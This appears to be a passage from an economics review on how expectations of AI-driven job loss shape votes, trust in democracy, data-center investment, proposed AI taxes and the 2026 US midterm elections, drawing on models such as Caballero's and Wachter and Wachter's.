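These votes took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about generative AI, which the survey measured in late 2023, can't have caused them. Voters' existing loyalties may have shaped what they believed about AI, or their occupations may have shaped both their beliefs and their votes. The comparison is more useful for showing which parties' voters are ready to hear warnings about AI. Borwein and colleagues expect AI to be easier to turn into a political issue than earlier automation, because it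 also threatens educated office workers and because parties have seen how much support others gained by opposing trade.

### Trust in democracy

Fear of AI may also change how people feel about the political system. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, combines a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries with experiments in the UK and the US. In the survey, people who thought AI replaces more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy. They were also less politically engaged with technology, for example by joining discussions about how to govern it (LMU Munich, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, 2026). Both links remained after Granulo and colleagues adjusted for political views and other personal characteristics.

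ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* dates the survey to 2021, when AI had done little to the labor market. The answers therefore mostly reflect expectations, which makes them more useful here than answers from 2026 would be. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, barely on the pessimistic side of the midpoint. People who are unhappy with the government may also expect the worst from technology, so the survey alone can't show which came first.

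In the experiments, about 1,200 people in each country read about a future in which AI either replaces more jobs than it creates or creates more than it replaces. Those who read about net job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. ScienceBlog calls the effect very large.

Comparing two opposite futures shows that the story people read affects trust, but not whether the bad future lowered it or the good one raised it. Some respondents may also have described how they would feel if the imagined future came true, instead of how they feel today. As with policy views, an effect measured minutes after reading a story may not last until the next election.

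Other experiments give only partial support. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about automation did not lower trust in politicians, though good news raised it slightly. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement did not make people less likely to sign a petition. The results may differ because a petition, unlike a story about job losses, gives people something specific to do about AI. Granulo thinks it could help to tell people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on jobs. Researchers could test this by adding a concrete proposal, such as a tax on AI profits, to the story about job losses and seeing whether trust and willingness to take part recover.

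## How expectations feed back into AI investment

Expectations about AI can also change when it arrives. If investors expect AI to be very profitable, they bid up the shares of the companies that build it. High share prices encourage those companies to build data centers, and the added computing power lets them train and run more capable models, so AI arrives sooner. Workers' fears can delay it. If workers spend less because they expect to lose pay, firms have fewer customers for what AI produces and less reason to invest in it.

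### What companies are spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of the five largest builders of AI data centers from their regulatory filings and earnings announcements. The table shows this spending in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
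| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures are the companies' own forecasts, except Microsoft's, which comes from analysts. No company had given formal guidance for 2027 by June 2026, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figures from contracts and statements in the filings. Some of the spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so most of the growth since then is probably for AI. The 2026 total is about 2.4% of US GDP, although the companies spend part of it abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

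Companies have also signed contracts for later years. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

The largest companies have mostly funded their AI investment with their own cash and, increasingly, debt, rather than by selling shares. But managers can infer from a high share price that investors value a dollar of data center at more than a dollar, and lenders usually charge a borrower less interest when its shares are worth more. The BIS also describes circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs that then commit to buying their chips or computing power. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion without any new money from outside. Investors who take those sales as a sign of demand may then bid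 up its shares.

Data centers bring AI automation closer only if a lack of computing power is holding it back. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) argues that replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computing power than those workers use now. If so, companies that build data centers because they expect this to happen are removing one of the obstacles to it.

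### Two outcomes with the same technology

Caballero (2026) shows in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* how high share prices and heavy investment can justify each other. In the model, workers spend all their wages, and capitalists own all the capital, which can be ordinary machines or AI that does the work of people.

Normally, each extra machine earns less than the one before, because the same number of workers has to run more machines. AI also adds to the workforce, so the return on capital stays level while firms deploy AI. The return starts to fall again once limits on data, computing power or organization stop firms from using more AI.

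AI shifts income from workers to capitalists. In Caballero's numerical example, labor's share of income falls from 67% to 46%. Capitalists save a larger part of their income as they get richer, so total savings grow and investors have to accept a lower return.

The table shows both effects in Caballero's example, with capital in the low outcome set to 100. The required return on capital includes about five percentage points to replace worn-out equipment.

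| Capital | What it earns per year | What it must earn to satisfy investors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 119 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| 171 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 286 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 354 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

When the capital stock is 100, capital earns the return investors need, so nobody has a reason to build more. If firms expand it to 119 and stop, capital earns 5.8% when investors need 6.3%, and the firms regret expanding. But if firms expand it to 354, a return of 4.7% is enough, because capitalists have become much richer and save more. The economy can therefore settle at either 100 or 354 with the same technology. The earned and required returns also match at 171, but any small push moves the economy away from there.

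The stock of equipment grows from 100 to 354 only if investors first believe in the high outcome. Share prices then jump above the cost of the equipment behind them, which makes it profitable to build more. Firms deploy AI, capitalists get richer, and interest rates fall, which justifies the earlier rise in share prices. By the end, share prices have returned to their usual ratio to the cost of equipment. The boom also requires that companies can expand at a moderate speed. If they can expand only very slowly, high share prices produce little new capital, and if they can expand very fast, no path of share prices leads to the high outcome.

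Suppose capital has reached 150 when investors lose confidence, perhaps because a large bank has failed. Share prices drop, firms stop building, and equipment wears out faster than they replace it. Capital falls back to 100. At that level capitalists are poorer and save less, which justifies the lower share prices even though nobody has learned anything bad about AI.

If AI turns out to be productive enough, the economy reaches the high outcome whatever investors believe. If it is disappointing enough, only the low outcome is possible. Large government deficits, higher borrowing costs and equipment that becomes obsolete quickly can also rule out the high outcome, because each raises the return that capital must earn. In Caballero's example, adding less than one percentage point to borrowing costs would rule it out. Caballero cites a financing deal for a Meta data center in which the debt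 yielded at least one point more than comparable Meta bonds. Because the example's numbers are illustrative, this comparison shows only how fragile the high outcome could be.

Caballero calls the model a possibility argument and doesn't claim that today's share prices fit it. The model contains no risk, so its investors don't demand extra return for the risk of a crash. Real investors would, which makes the high outcome harder to sustain. Bond yields are not a simple test of the model, because its interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only later.

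An investment boom can end in a crash even when the technology behind it is a real breakthrough. The BIS lists the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each, investors put in more money than commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed when they stopped. But the BIS chose these four as warnings, so they don't show how often such booms end badly.

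The boom depends on workers' savings only at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 and needs to invest 20 to keep automating. Owners of machines and AI receive 40 and save 40% of it, or 16, so workers have to supply the other 4. If automation raises the owners' income to 60, they save 24 and can fund the investment themselves. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* calls this point breakaway and shows that automation can help an economy reach it even while lowering output. If output fell to 95 and owners received 57, they would still save 22.8, more than the 20 needed.

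### What the spending implies that firms believe

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer how productive firms think AI is. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 was just enough to maintain $620 billion of it. In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. If AI companies become 2.7 times as productive, they want about $1,667 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they would have to spend

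155 + (1,667 − 620) + 3 × 417 ≈ $2,450 billion

to replace one year's wear on the old equipment, buy the new equipment, and replace wear on the larger stock for three years. The four years of spending in the filings and estimates also add up to about $2,450 billion. Wachter and Wachter conclude that firms believe in a productivity jump of about 2.7 times, which would add about 5% to GDP by 2030.

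Wachter and Wachter get the higher figures in their range by assuming that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
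| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The investment data therefore support the 5% figure much more directly than the 58% figure. The 5% figure is also close to the forecast of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who expected rapid AI progress to raise output by about 4% after five years.

Even the 2.7 depends on several assumptions. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, it would fall to about 2.4. If half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged, it would rise to about 4.4. The AI sector would then have started half as large, so the first 4.4-fold jump would add as much to GDP as the 2.7-fold jump, but later 4.4-fold jumps would add far more.

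Firms may also be investing for a productivity jump they expect but haven't seen. Wachter and Wachter assume that spending until 2027 responds only to a jump that has already happened. But in their model, a 50% chance of another jump next year raises the equipment that firms want from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion, even before that jump happens. By the same formula, the spending until 2027 would also make sense for firms that had seen no jump but thought there was a 50% chance each year that productivity would rise almost fivefold the following year. Spending data alone can't show whether firms are investing because of what they believe AI can do now or what they expect it to do later.

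The inference also assumes that the return investors require from AI companies has not changed. In Caballero's model, this required return falls during the boom, so firms build more with the same technology. If the required return on AI equipment fell from 15% to 10% a year, firms in Wachter and Wachter's model would want 22% more equipment, and the implied jump would be about 2.2 times instead of 2.7. But Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has, if anything, risen, which would mean firms expect an even larger jump.

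Managers may be too optimistic, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Competition can make this worse. Suppose five companies compete for an AI market worth $100 billion to the winner. If each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, each is willing to spend up to $40 billion, and together they could spend $200 billion. Calculated separately for each company, the implied productivity jump is 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle. Such different beliefs about the same technology suggest that some companies expect to take business from others.

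Wachter and Wachter also estimate how this outlook would affect interest rates and the equity premium. With moderate risk aversion, the risk-free rate rises by up to about half a percentage point. The equity premium rises by about three points, but only when AI makes up almost the whole economy. At the sizes in the table, it rises by between 0.03 and 0.6 points. In the model, shares pay off most in a boom, when people are already rich and need the money least, so they want a higher return for holding shares.

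Faster growth would also make US government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this added safety could lower Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, enough to cancel much or all of the rise in the risk-free rate. Their results are compatible with the finding that yields fell around AI model releases.

### When firms expect fewer customers

In Caballero's model, the shift of income from workers to owners lowers the cost of investment. But that shift can also shrink the market for what AI produces. In the BIS's "demand bottleneck" scenario, firms foresee this and stop investing before demand falls.

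Suppose a firm can automate a task for $100 million and would earn $15 million a year from it for ten years, $150 million in total. If the firm expects its customers' spending to shrink by 10% a year as other firms replace workers, it expects to earn only about $98 million, so it doesn't invest, even though its customers haven't yet cut their spending. If enough firms think this way, automation stalls for lack of demand and growth falls below its old trend. The BIS calculates that r-star, the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, would first rise as firms invest and later fall below its pre-AI level.

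This forecast is partly self-defeating, since workers keep their jobs if firms stop automating. In Caballero's model, by contrast, optimism leads firms to build the capital that justifies it.

Whether owners' income supports investment or undermines it depends on what owners want to buy. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where everyone eats fish and coconuts. If machines did all the work and the workers had no income, the 10 owners couldn't eat all the food. They would keep investing only if they wanted something else, such as larger houses or more machines. Caballero's capitalists always want more wealth, so their savings pay for new capital. In the BIS scenario, the profits from innovation depend on consumer spending, so more saving doesn't support investment.

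### The Citrini essay

In February 2026, Citrini Research (2026), a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its founder, James Van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028, and they call it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI. They see "no natural brake" on this loop. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls by 38%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

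Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. If so, the dip is a small example of the loss of confidence in Caballero's model, because the essay contained no news about the technology. But other events also affected prices that week, and no crash followed. Stocks fell again when war broke out with Iran, then recovered strongly. The BIS attributes the recovery partly to confidence in AI spending.

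Flight raised several objections to the essay:

- Replacing workers on this scale would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.
- Owners spend or invest their profits, so demand doesn't vanish with wages.
- Governments would probably respond with transfers or regulation.
- Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier.

Like Halperin, Flight argues that output can't rise while total demand collapses, because everything produced has a buyer. This is a good objection to what Van Geelen and Shah call "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but "never circulates through the real economy". But it doesn't rule out a slump like the one in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

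In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the essay stops after the layoffs and ignores prices. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people buy more of it and have more money left for other things. This weakens the loop but may not stop it. A household with a $2,000 monthly mortgage gains little from cheaper legal advice if it has lost its income, and it may not be able to wait for other prices to fall. In *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, Bloch starts from the same premise as Citrini and reaches the opposite conclusion.

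### Spending less before or after the layoffs

Almost all of the lost spending in Citrini's loop comes from people who have already lost work or pay. Only one line mentions that workers who expect to earn less would rationally spend less. When workers save in advance, spending falls earlier and the later drop is smaller.

The worker from the earlier two-period example earned 100, thought there was a 20% chance that AI would cut her income to 40, and saved 10.6. The table shows average spending in a large group of such workers, assuming their jobs don't depend on each other's spending.

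| What happens | Spending before AI arrives | Spending after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects AI, and 20% lose income | 100 | 88 |
| Everyone fears it, and 20% lose income | 89.4 | 98.6 |
| Everyone fears it, and nobody loses income | 89.4 | 110.6 |

If workers' fear of layoffs is correct, total spending over the two periods is the same with or without the fear. Saving in advance causes an earlier slump but supports firms' sales when the layoffs come. If the fear is mistaken, sales fall and then recover when workers spend their savings. In practice, firms may dismiss people when sales first fall, so some workers could lose their jobs even if the fear is mistaken.

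Such a slump would probably be small for now. Even if every US household worried about losing a job saved as much as this worker, spending would fall by only about $250 billion a year. That is less than the $374 billion by which the five companies plan to raise their capital spending in 2026, though some of that goes to suppliers abroad. A fall in share prices is the greater danger, because it would reduce both investment and spending by wealthy households, and more workers might start to save out of fear.

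### Do skill shortages speed up investment?

When people avoid an occupation because they expect AI to take it over, its pay can rise, which gives firms a stronger reason to automate it. Higher pay also makes automation worthwhile at higher prices for computing power, which weakens the limit that Flight describes.

So far, this effect is probably too small to explain much of the investment boom. Earnings in the occupations most at risk from computers have risen only slightly faster than in the safest ones, while the AI companies' spending has grown nearly fivefold in four years.

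Shortages can also slow investment if AI needs the missing workers. Data centers need electricians and construction crews, and if students leave computer science because of AI, there could be fewer people to build AI systems. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* models an economy in which AI makes skilled workers more productive. The economy ends up with less capital when automation makes it harder for others to become skilled than when it makes it easier. This result compares economies that have fully adjusted, and it depends on assumptions about how automation affects skills. But it suggests that firms gain more from AI when people avoid the jobs it can do, and less when people give up on the skills it needs.

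## How expectations shape AI policy before displacement

Firms and workers also respond to the laws they expect. A government that believes AI will take many jobs has to decide whether to act on the forecast or wait until the losses appear.

Acting early makes sense partly because training takes years. If AI will do most translation by 2030, a four-year program to move translators into another field has to start in 2026. Workers also have more bargaining power before the technology arrives. Truck drivers can stop deliveries by striking while trucks need drivers. Once self-driving trucks work, the drivers can still vote, but a strike costs firms much less.

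Governments have reason to wait before retraining workers, because the forecast may be wrong and nobody yet knows who will lose pay. Suppose a government can put 100 translators through a two-year course that costs $15,000 each and fully protects their pay. Training all of them now costs $1.5 million. If the government waits, it trains only those whose pay AI has cut, but each of them earns $20,000 a year less during the course, which brings the total cost per person to $55,000. Waiting therefore costs $1.65 million if 30 translators lose pay and $550,000 if 10 do. It is cheaper than training everyone now if fewer than about 27% lose pay. The calculation assumes that the government knows what to teach. If the US had cut its training places for radiologists after Hinton's 2016 warning, its shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

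Governments lose little by making some preparations, even if the forecast is wrong. LawAI, a research organization, recommends "radical optionality", which means avoiding overregulation now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers that a government would need later. Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) describes a bill that fits this approach, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. But a count of layoffs could miss most of AI's effect, which so far seems to be on junior hiring.

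### Promises that nobody has to keep

Waiting also requires workers to trust a future government. Congress could promise today to tax AI profits in 2036 and share the money with displaced workers, but the Congress of 2036 will decide whether to keep that promise. By then the AI companies may be far richer, and the workers may have little bargaining power left. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone gains from making a promise now but will gain from breaking it later.

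Suppose the government promises the translator from the earlier examples $10,000 for each of the 25 years in which she expects to earn $20,000 less, or $250,000 in total. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that later governments will pay, the promise is worth $100,000 to her. A law that keeps AI out of translation for six extra years would save her $120,000 in wages, so she prefers the law. If she could rely on the promise, it would be worth about twice as much to her as the law. Doubt about later payments therefore raises demand for action now, especially for rules that slow AI down.

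Investors, by contrast, doubt that taxes will stay low. A government that wants a data center gains by promising low taxes before it is built. Once it is built, the owner will run it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, so the government can raise the tax without losing the building. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. This is good for workers because shares they already own are harder to take back than a promise of future payments. But investors know that nothing stops a later Congress from passing a second one-time tax.

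### An announced tax on AI returns

Suppose a data center costs $100 million and earns $30 million a year after running costs for five years. If investors want a return of 10% a year, those earnings are worth $113.7 million when the firm builds, a gain of $13.7 million.

The government now announces a 30% tax on these earnings, starting in three years. The tax takes $9 million a year once it applies.

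| When the firm builds | Years of earnings the tax applies to | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 of 5 | $2.0 million |
| In one year | 3 of 5 | −$4.8 million |
| In two years | 4 of 5 | −$12.2 million |
| In three years | All 5 | −$20.4 million |

The announcement should lead firms to hurry to build this year and then stop. AI might even arrive a little sooner as a result, with the slowdown coming later. In practice, investment wouldn't stop completely, because computing power would become scarce and its price would rise.

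The tax can also move investment abroad. Suppose the same data center would cost $108 million in a country without the tax, and the firm would gain $5.7 million by building it there. Before the announcement the firm would gain more than that at home, so it builds at home. Afterward it would gain only $2.0 million at home, so it builds abroad.

The size of these effects depends on how much investors believe the announcement. If they give the tax a 50% chance of taking effect, a data center built next year still has an expected gain of $4.5 million, and firms keep building. So a tax that nobody fully believes in does little to discourage investment or reassure workers.

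A tax on sales to domestic customers applies wherever the data center is. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares several ways to tax automation. It rates the risk to innovation as high for raising corporation tax and low for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process and companies charge for. These ratings are judgments, and a token tax would still lower the return on a data center if companies didn't pass it on to customers.

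### How long a robot tax should last

Economic theory usually implies that governments should not tax machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government should normally let firms produce as efficiently as they can, and should redistribute income by taxing people. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) found an exception for workers who chose routine occupations in the past and can no longer switch, because a tax on robots slows the fall in their pay.

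The best robot tax, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU, is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax falls because the workers it protects retire. Young people choose their occupations knowing about robots, and a permanent tax would encourage them to enter jobs that machines do better.

The result assumes that young people can tell which occupations will last. Someone who trained as a programmer in 2020 to be safe from automation was in much the same position by 2026 as a factory worker whose job went to a robot. If each generation of AI models leaves another group of workers with obsolete skills, the reason for the tax doesn't disappear after 30 years. The result also depends on some occupations remaining safe. If AI takes over most occupations at about the same time, knowing this in advance doesn't help a 20-year-old choose one.

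A scheduled tax cut can itself lead firms to delay buying machines. If the tax on a machine that costs 100 is due to drop from 7% to 3% next year, a firm that would save less than 4 by using the machine this year should wait. Tax cuts this small cause only short delays.

*The AI Layoff Trap* also argues for a temporary tax, but for a different reason. When a firm replaces workers, those workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. If one of ten equal firms automates and total sales fall by $1 million as a result, that firm loses $100,000 and the other nine lose $900,000, so its tax should be $900,000. The tax shrinks as displaced workers find new jobs. To charge it, the government has to know how much each firm has automated, which is difficult, though records of AI purchases may make it easier.

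Both arguments depend on what happens to displaced workers. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax ends when the stranded workers retire, even if they never find other work. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* could end in a few years if retraining goes well, or last much longer if it doesn't.

### Slowing AI down while learning about it

A government could also limit how quickly firms adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful, with society learning about the harm over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

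Suppose that using AI throughout an industry brings a benefit of 10 this year and later benefits worth 50 if it proves safe. There is a 20% chance that it does lasting damage worth 100, and everybody finds out after a year. Starting now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30

and waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. Waiting gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20. If society could repair the damage for 30, starting now would be worth 44 and waiting would be a mistake. The case for delay therefore depends on the harm being hard to undo.

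In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster progress can be a reason to adopt AI more slowly if the damage it could cause is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. For example, faster progress might raise the lasting damage from 100 to 150 while this year's benefit stays at 10, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 30 instead of 20. The usual argument that a more powerful technology is worth adopting sooner doesn't account for this larger loss.

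Acemoglu and Lensman focus on risks such as misuse, and it isn't clear that their result applies to job losses. These losses are probably harder to undo for workers than for firms. Firms can rehire, but a translator who leaves the trade at 50 probably won't return, and a school that closes its translation program loses its teachers.

The other assumption is that society learns by waiting. If people find out about the harm only by using AI, they learn nothing under a ban. In the example, a trial in a tenth of the industry is worth 1 + 40 − 2 = 39, nearly as much as waiting would be if the harm became known without anyone using AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend something similar. Developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and a regulator can't see what a developer expects, so a tax set to match the expected harm doesn't work.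 The regulator should instead decide whether to allow a release at once or require a trial, and after a trial whether to allow the release or withdraw the system. A trial reveals faults in a system much better than it reveals effects on employment, because one firm's layoffs hardly change total spending or the number of people looking for work, whereas layoffs at every firm would change both.

### Bills and campaigns based on forecasts

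The Teamsters union campaigned early against self-driving trucks. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that the union supported, which would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. California did not allow driverless heavy trucks on its roads at the time, so legislators were responding to expected automation. Such a rule would remove most of the savings from a driverless truck, since the firm would pay for both the machine and the driver. If young people expected the rule to last, they would also have less reason to avoid trucking.

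In 2026 members of Congress introduced many bills about AI and jobs. The table shows six of them.

| Bill | What it would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make large employers report AI-related layoffs | At once |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Improve tracking and job forecasts, and study rapid retraining | At once |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Tax technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net | At once |
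| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Give Americans shares in three AI companies | Once |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax AI companies to pay for public jobs | At once, with higher rates as unemployment rises |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more workers | Up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5% |

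Supporters of two Senate bills describe them as preparation for job losses from AI. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is meant as a safeguard, and that mass unemployment from AI has not yet appeared. In an endorsement included in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a former White House official praises stronger protection "before the disruption hits". The president of the Teamsters also supports Kelly's bill.

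Tying a policy to unemployment partly addresses both reasons to wait. Lawmakers don't have to know in advance whether the forecast is right or which workers will lose out. In Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth points out that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax will raise little money. Tying the tax to unemployment also helps with commitment, because the higher rate takes effect without another vote. A later Congress could still repeal the tax, but that would be harder than not passing it in the first place.

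The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for AI policy, though. Suppose that of every 100 adults, 60 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so unemployment is 3/63, or 4.8%. Six people then lose their jobs to AI. If they all look for work, unemployment rises to 14.3%. If none of them look for work, it rises only to 5.3%, below the 8.5% at which Wyden's bill would extend benefits. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected rapid AI progress to push many people out of the labor force, a case the trigger would miss. The trigger would also raise taxes on AI in a recession that AI did not cause.

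Casar's tax would start at 2% of the value of tokens sold or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5% or lower. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Casar argues that such a tax works even if employers fire people before AI companies make a profit. This is an advantage over a tax on profits. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A profits tax would have collected nothing, while 3% of the revenue is about $490 million. That would pay for roughly 10,000 public jobs for a year at $50,000 each, so the starting rate would fund something closer to a pilot than to insurance against mass unemployment.

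AI companies' own forecasts are part of the case for taxing them. The essay *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of unemployment as high as in the Great Depression. Amodei has also called a 3% tax on AI revenue a reasonable solution. Forecasts that AI will replace workers can attract investors and also make a tax more likely.

South Korea adopted what researchers often call the first robot tax when it reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. Cutting a subsidy also avoids the common objection that robots are hard to define for tax purposes. But South Korean factories already used many robots, so the policy was at least partly a response to earlier automation. In China, the Beijing arbitration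 decision against dismissing workers because of AI protects people who already have jobs, but it gives firms that expect AI to improve a reason not to hire anyone they couldn't later dismiss.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 by wide margins. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses from AI, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

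After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, point to a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

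Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, and estimates the spending at about $60 million. It found only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, so it has a reason to count generously. The report argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying for them, which is true, but this is evidence only of what the campaigns believed. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million ad purchase in four closely fought House districts as a test of AI anxiety. It was a weak test even if Democrats won all four, because they gained seats across the country.

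The ads in Tech Oversight's count most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption, and they rarely asked voters to think about jobs in 2035. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered because it added to broader worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. This is consistent with the survey experiments, where general news about automation barely changed the policies people wanted.

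### Why fear of AI ends up at the data center

AI did decide votes on data centers. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted against unchecked data center development in local ballot measures. Some voted for a temporary halt and others for a ban or new conditions. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). A charter is usually harder to change than an ordinary law, so voters who don't trust later councils have a good reason to prefer it.

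Someone who fears losing her job to AI can vote on a data center near her house, but not on whether firms in another state replace their bookkeepers. It's less clear that fear for jobs had much to do with votes on data centers. Higher electricity bills, noise and construction traffic are immediate problems that people would object to even if they expected AI to create jobs. Researchers could separate fear for jobs from these other objections by comparing precincts that are equally close to a proposed data center but differ in how many residents work in occupations exposed to AI.

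A local ban on data centers does almost nothing to protect jobs, because a firm can replace a bookkeeper in Ohio with computing power from Texas. Many bans together could make computing power scarcer, which would tighten the limit on automation that Flight described. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term halts might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. But a halt raises no money for the people AI displaces, and it reduces the sales that a token tax would apply to.

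Public fear of AI also goes well beyond work. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The laws that come out of the election may therefore have little to do with jobs. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires safety standards, testing and approval for the most powerful models. Such a law could delay some AI systems, but it would pay nothing to a translator who loses her clients. Irwin and colleagues also describe a split among Democrats between progressives, who want to halt data centers, tax AI companies and protect workers, and business-friendly members, who prefer agreements in which developers compensate the local community.

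President Trump can veto any of this legislation. In September he called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", but Hashim thinks the defeat makes him more likely to sign a bill.

Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell in the week of the election, two months before the new Congress was due to meet, because investors expected data center construction to slow. Analysts quoted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) still expected strong capital spending on AI in 2027. The investors and the analysts can both be right, because share prices reflect profits many years ahead. A company that expects restrictions in 2028 also has a reason to build as much as it can in 2027.
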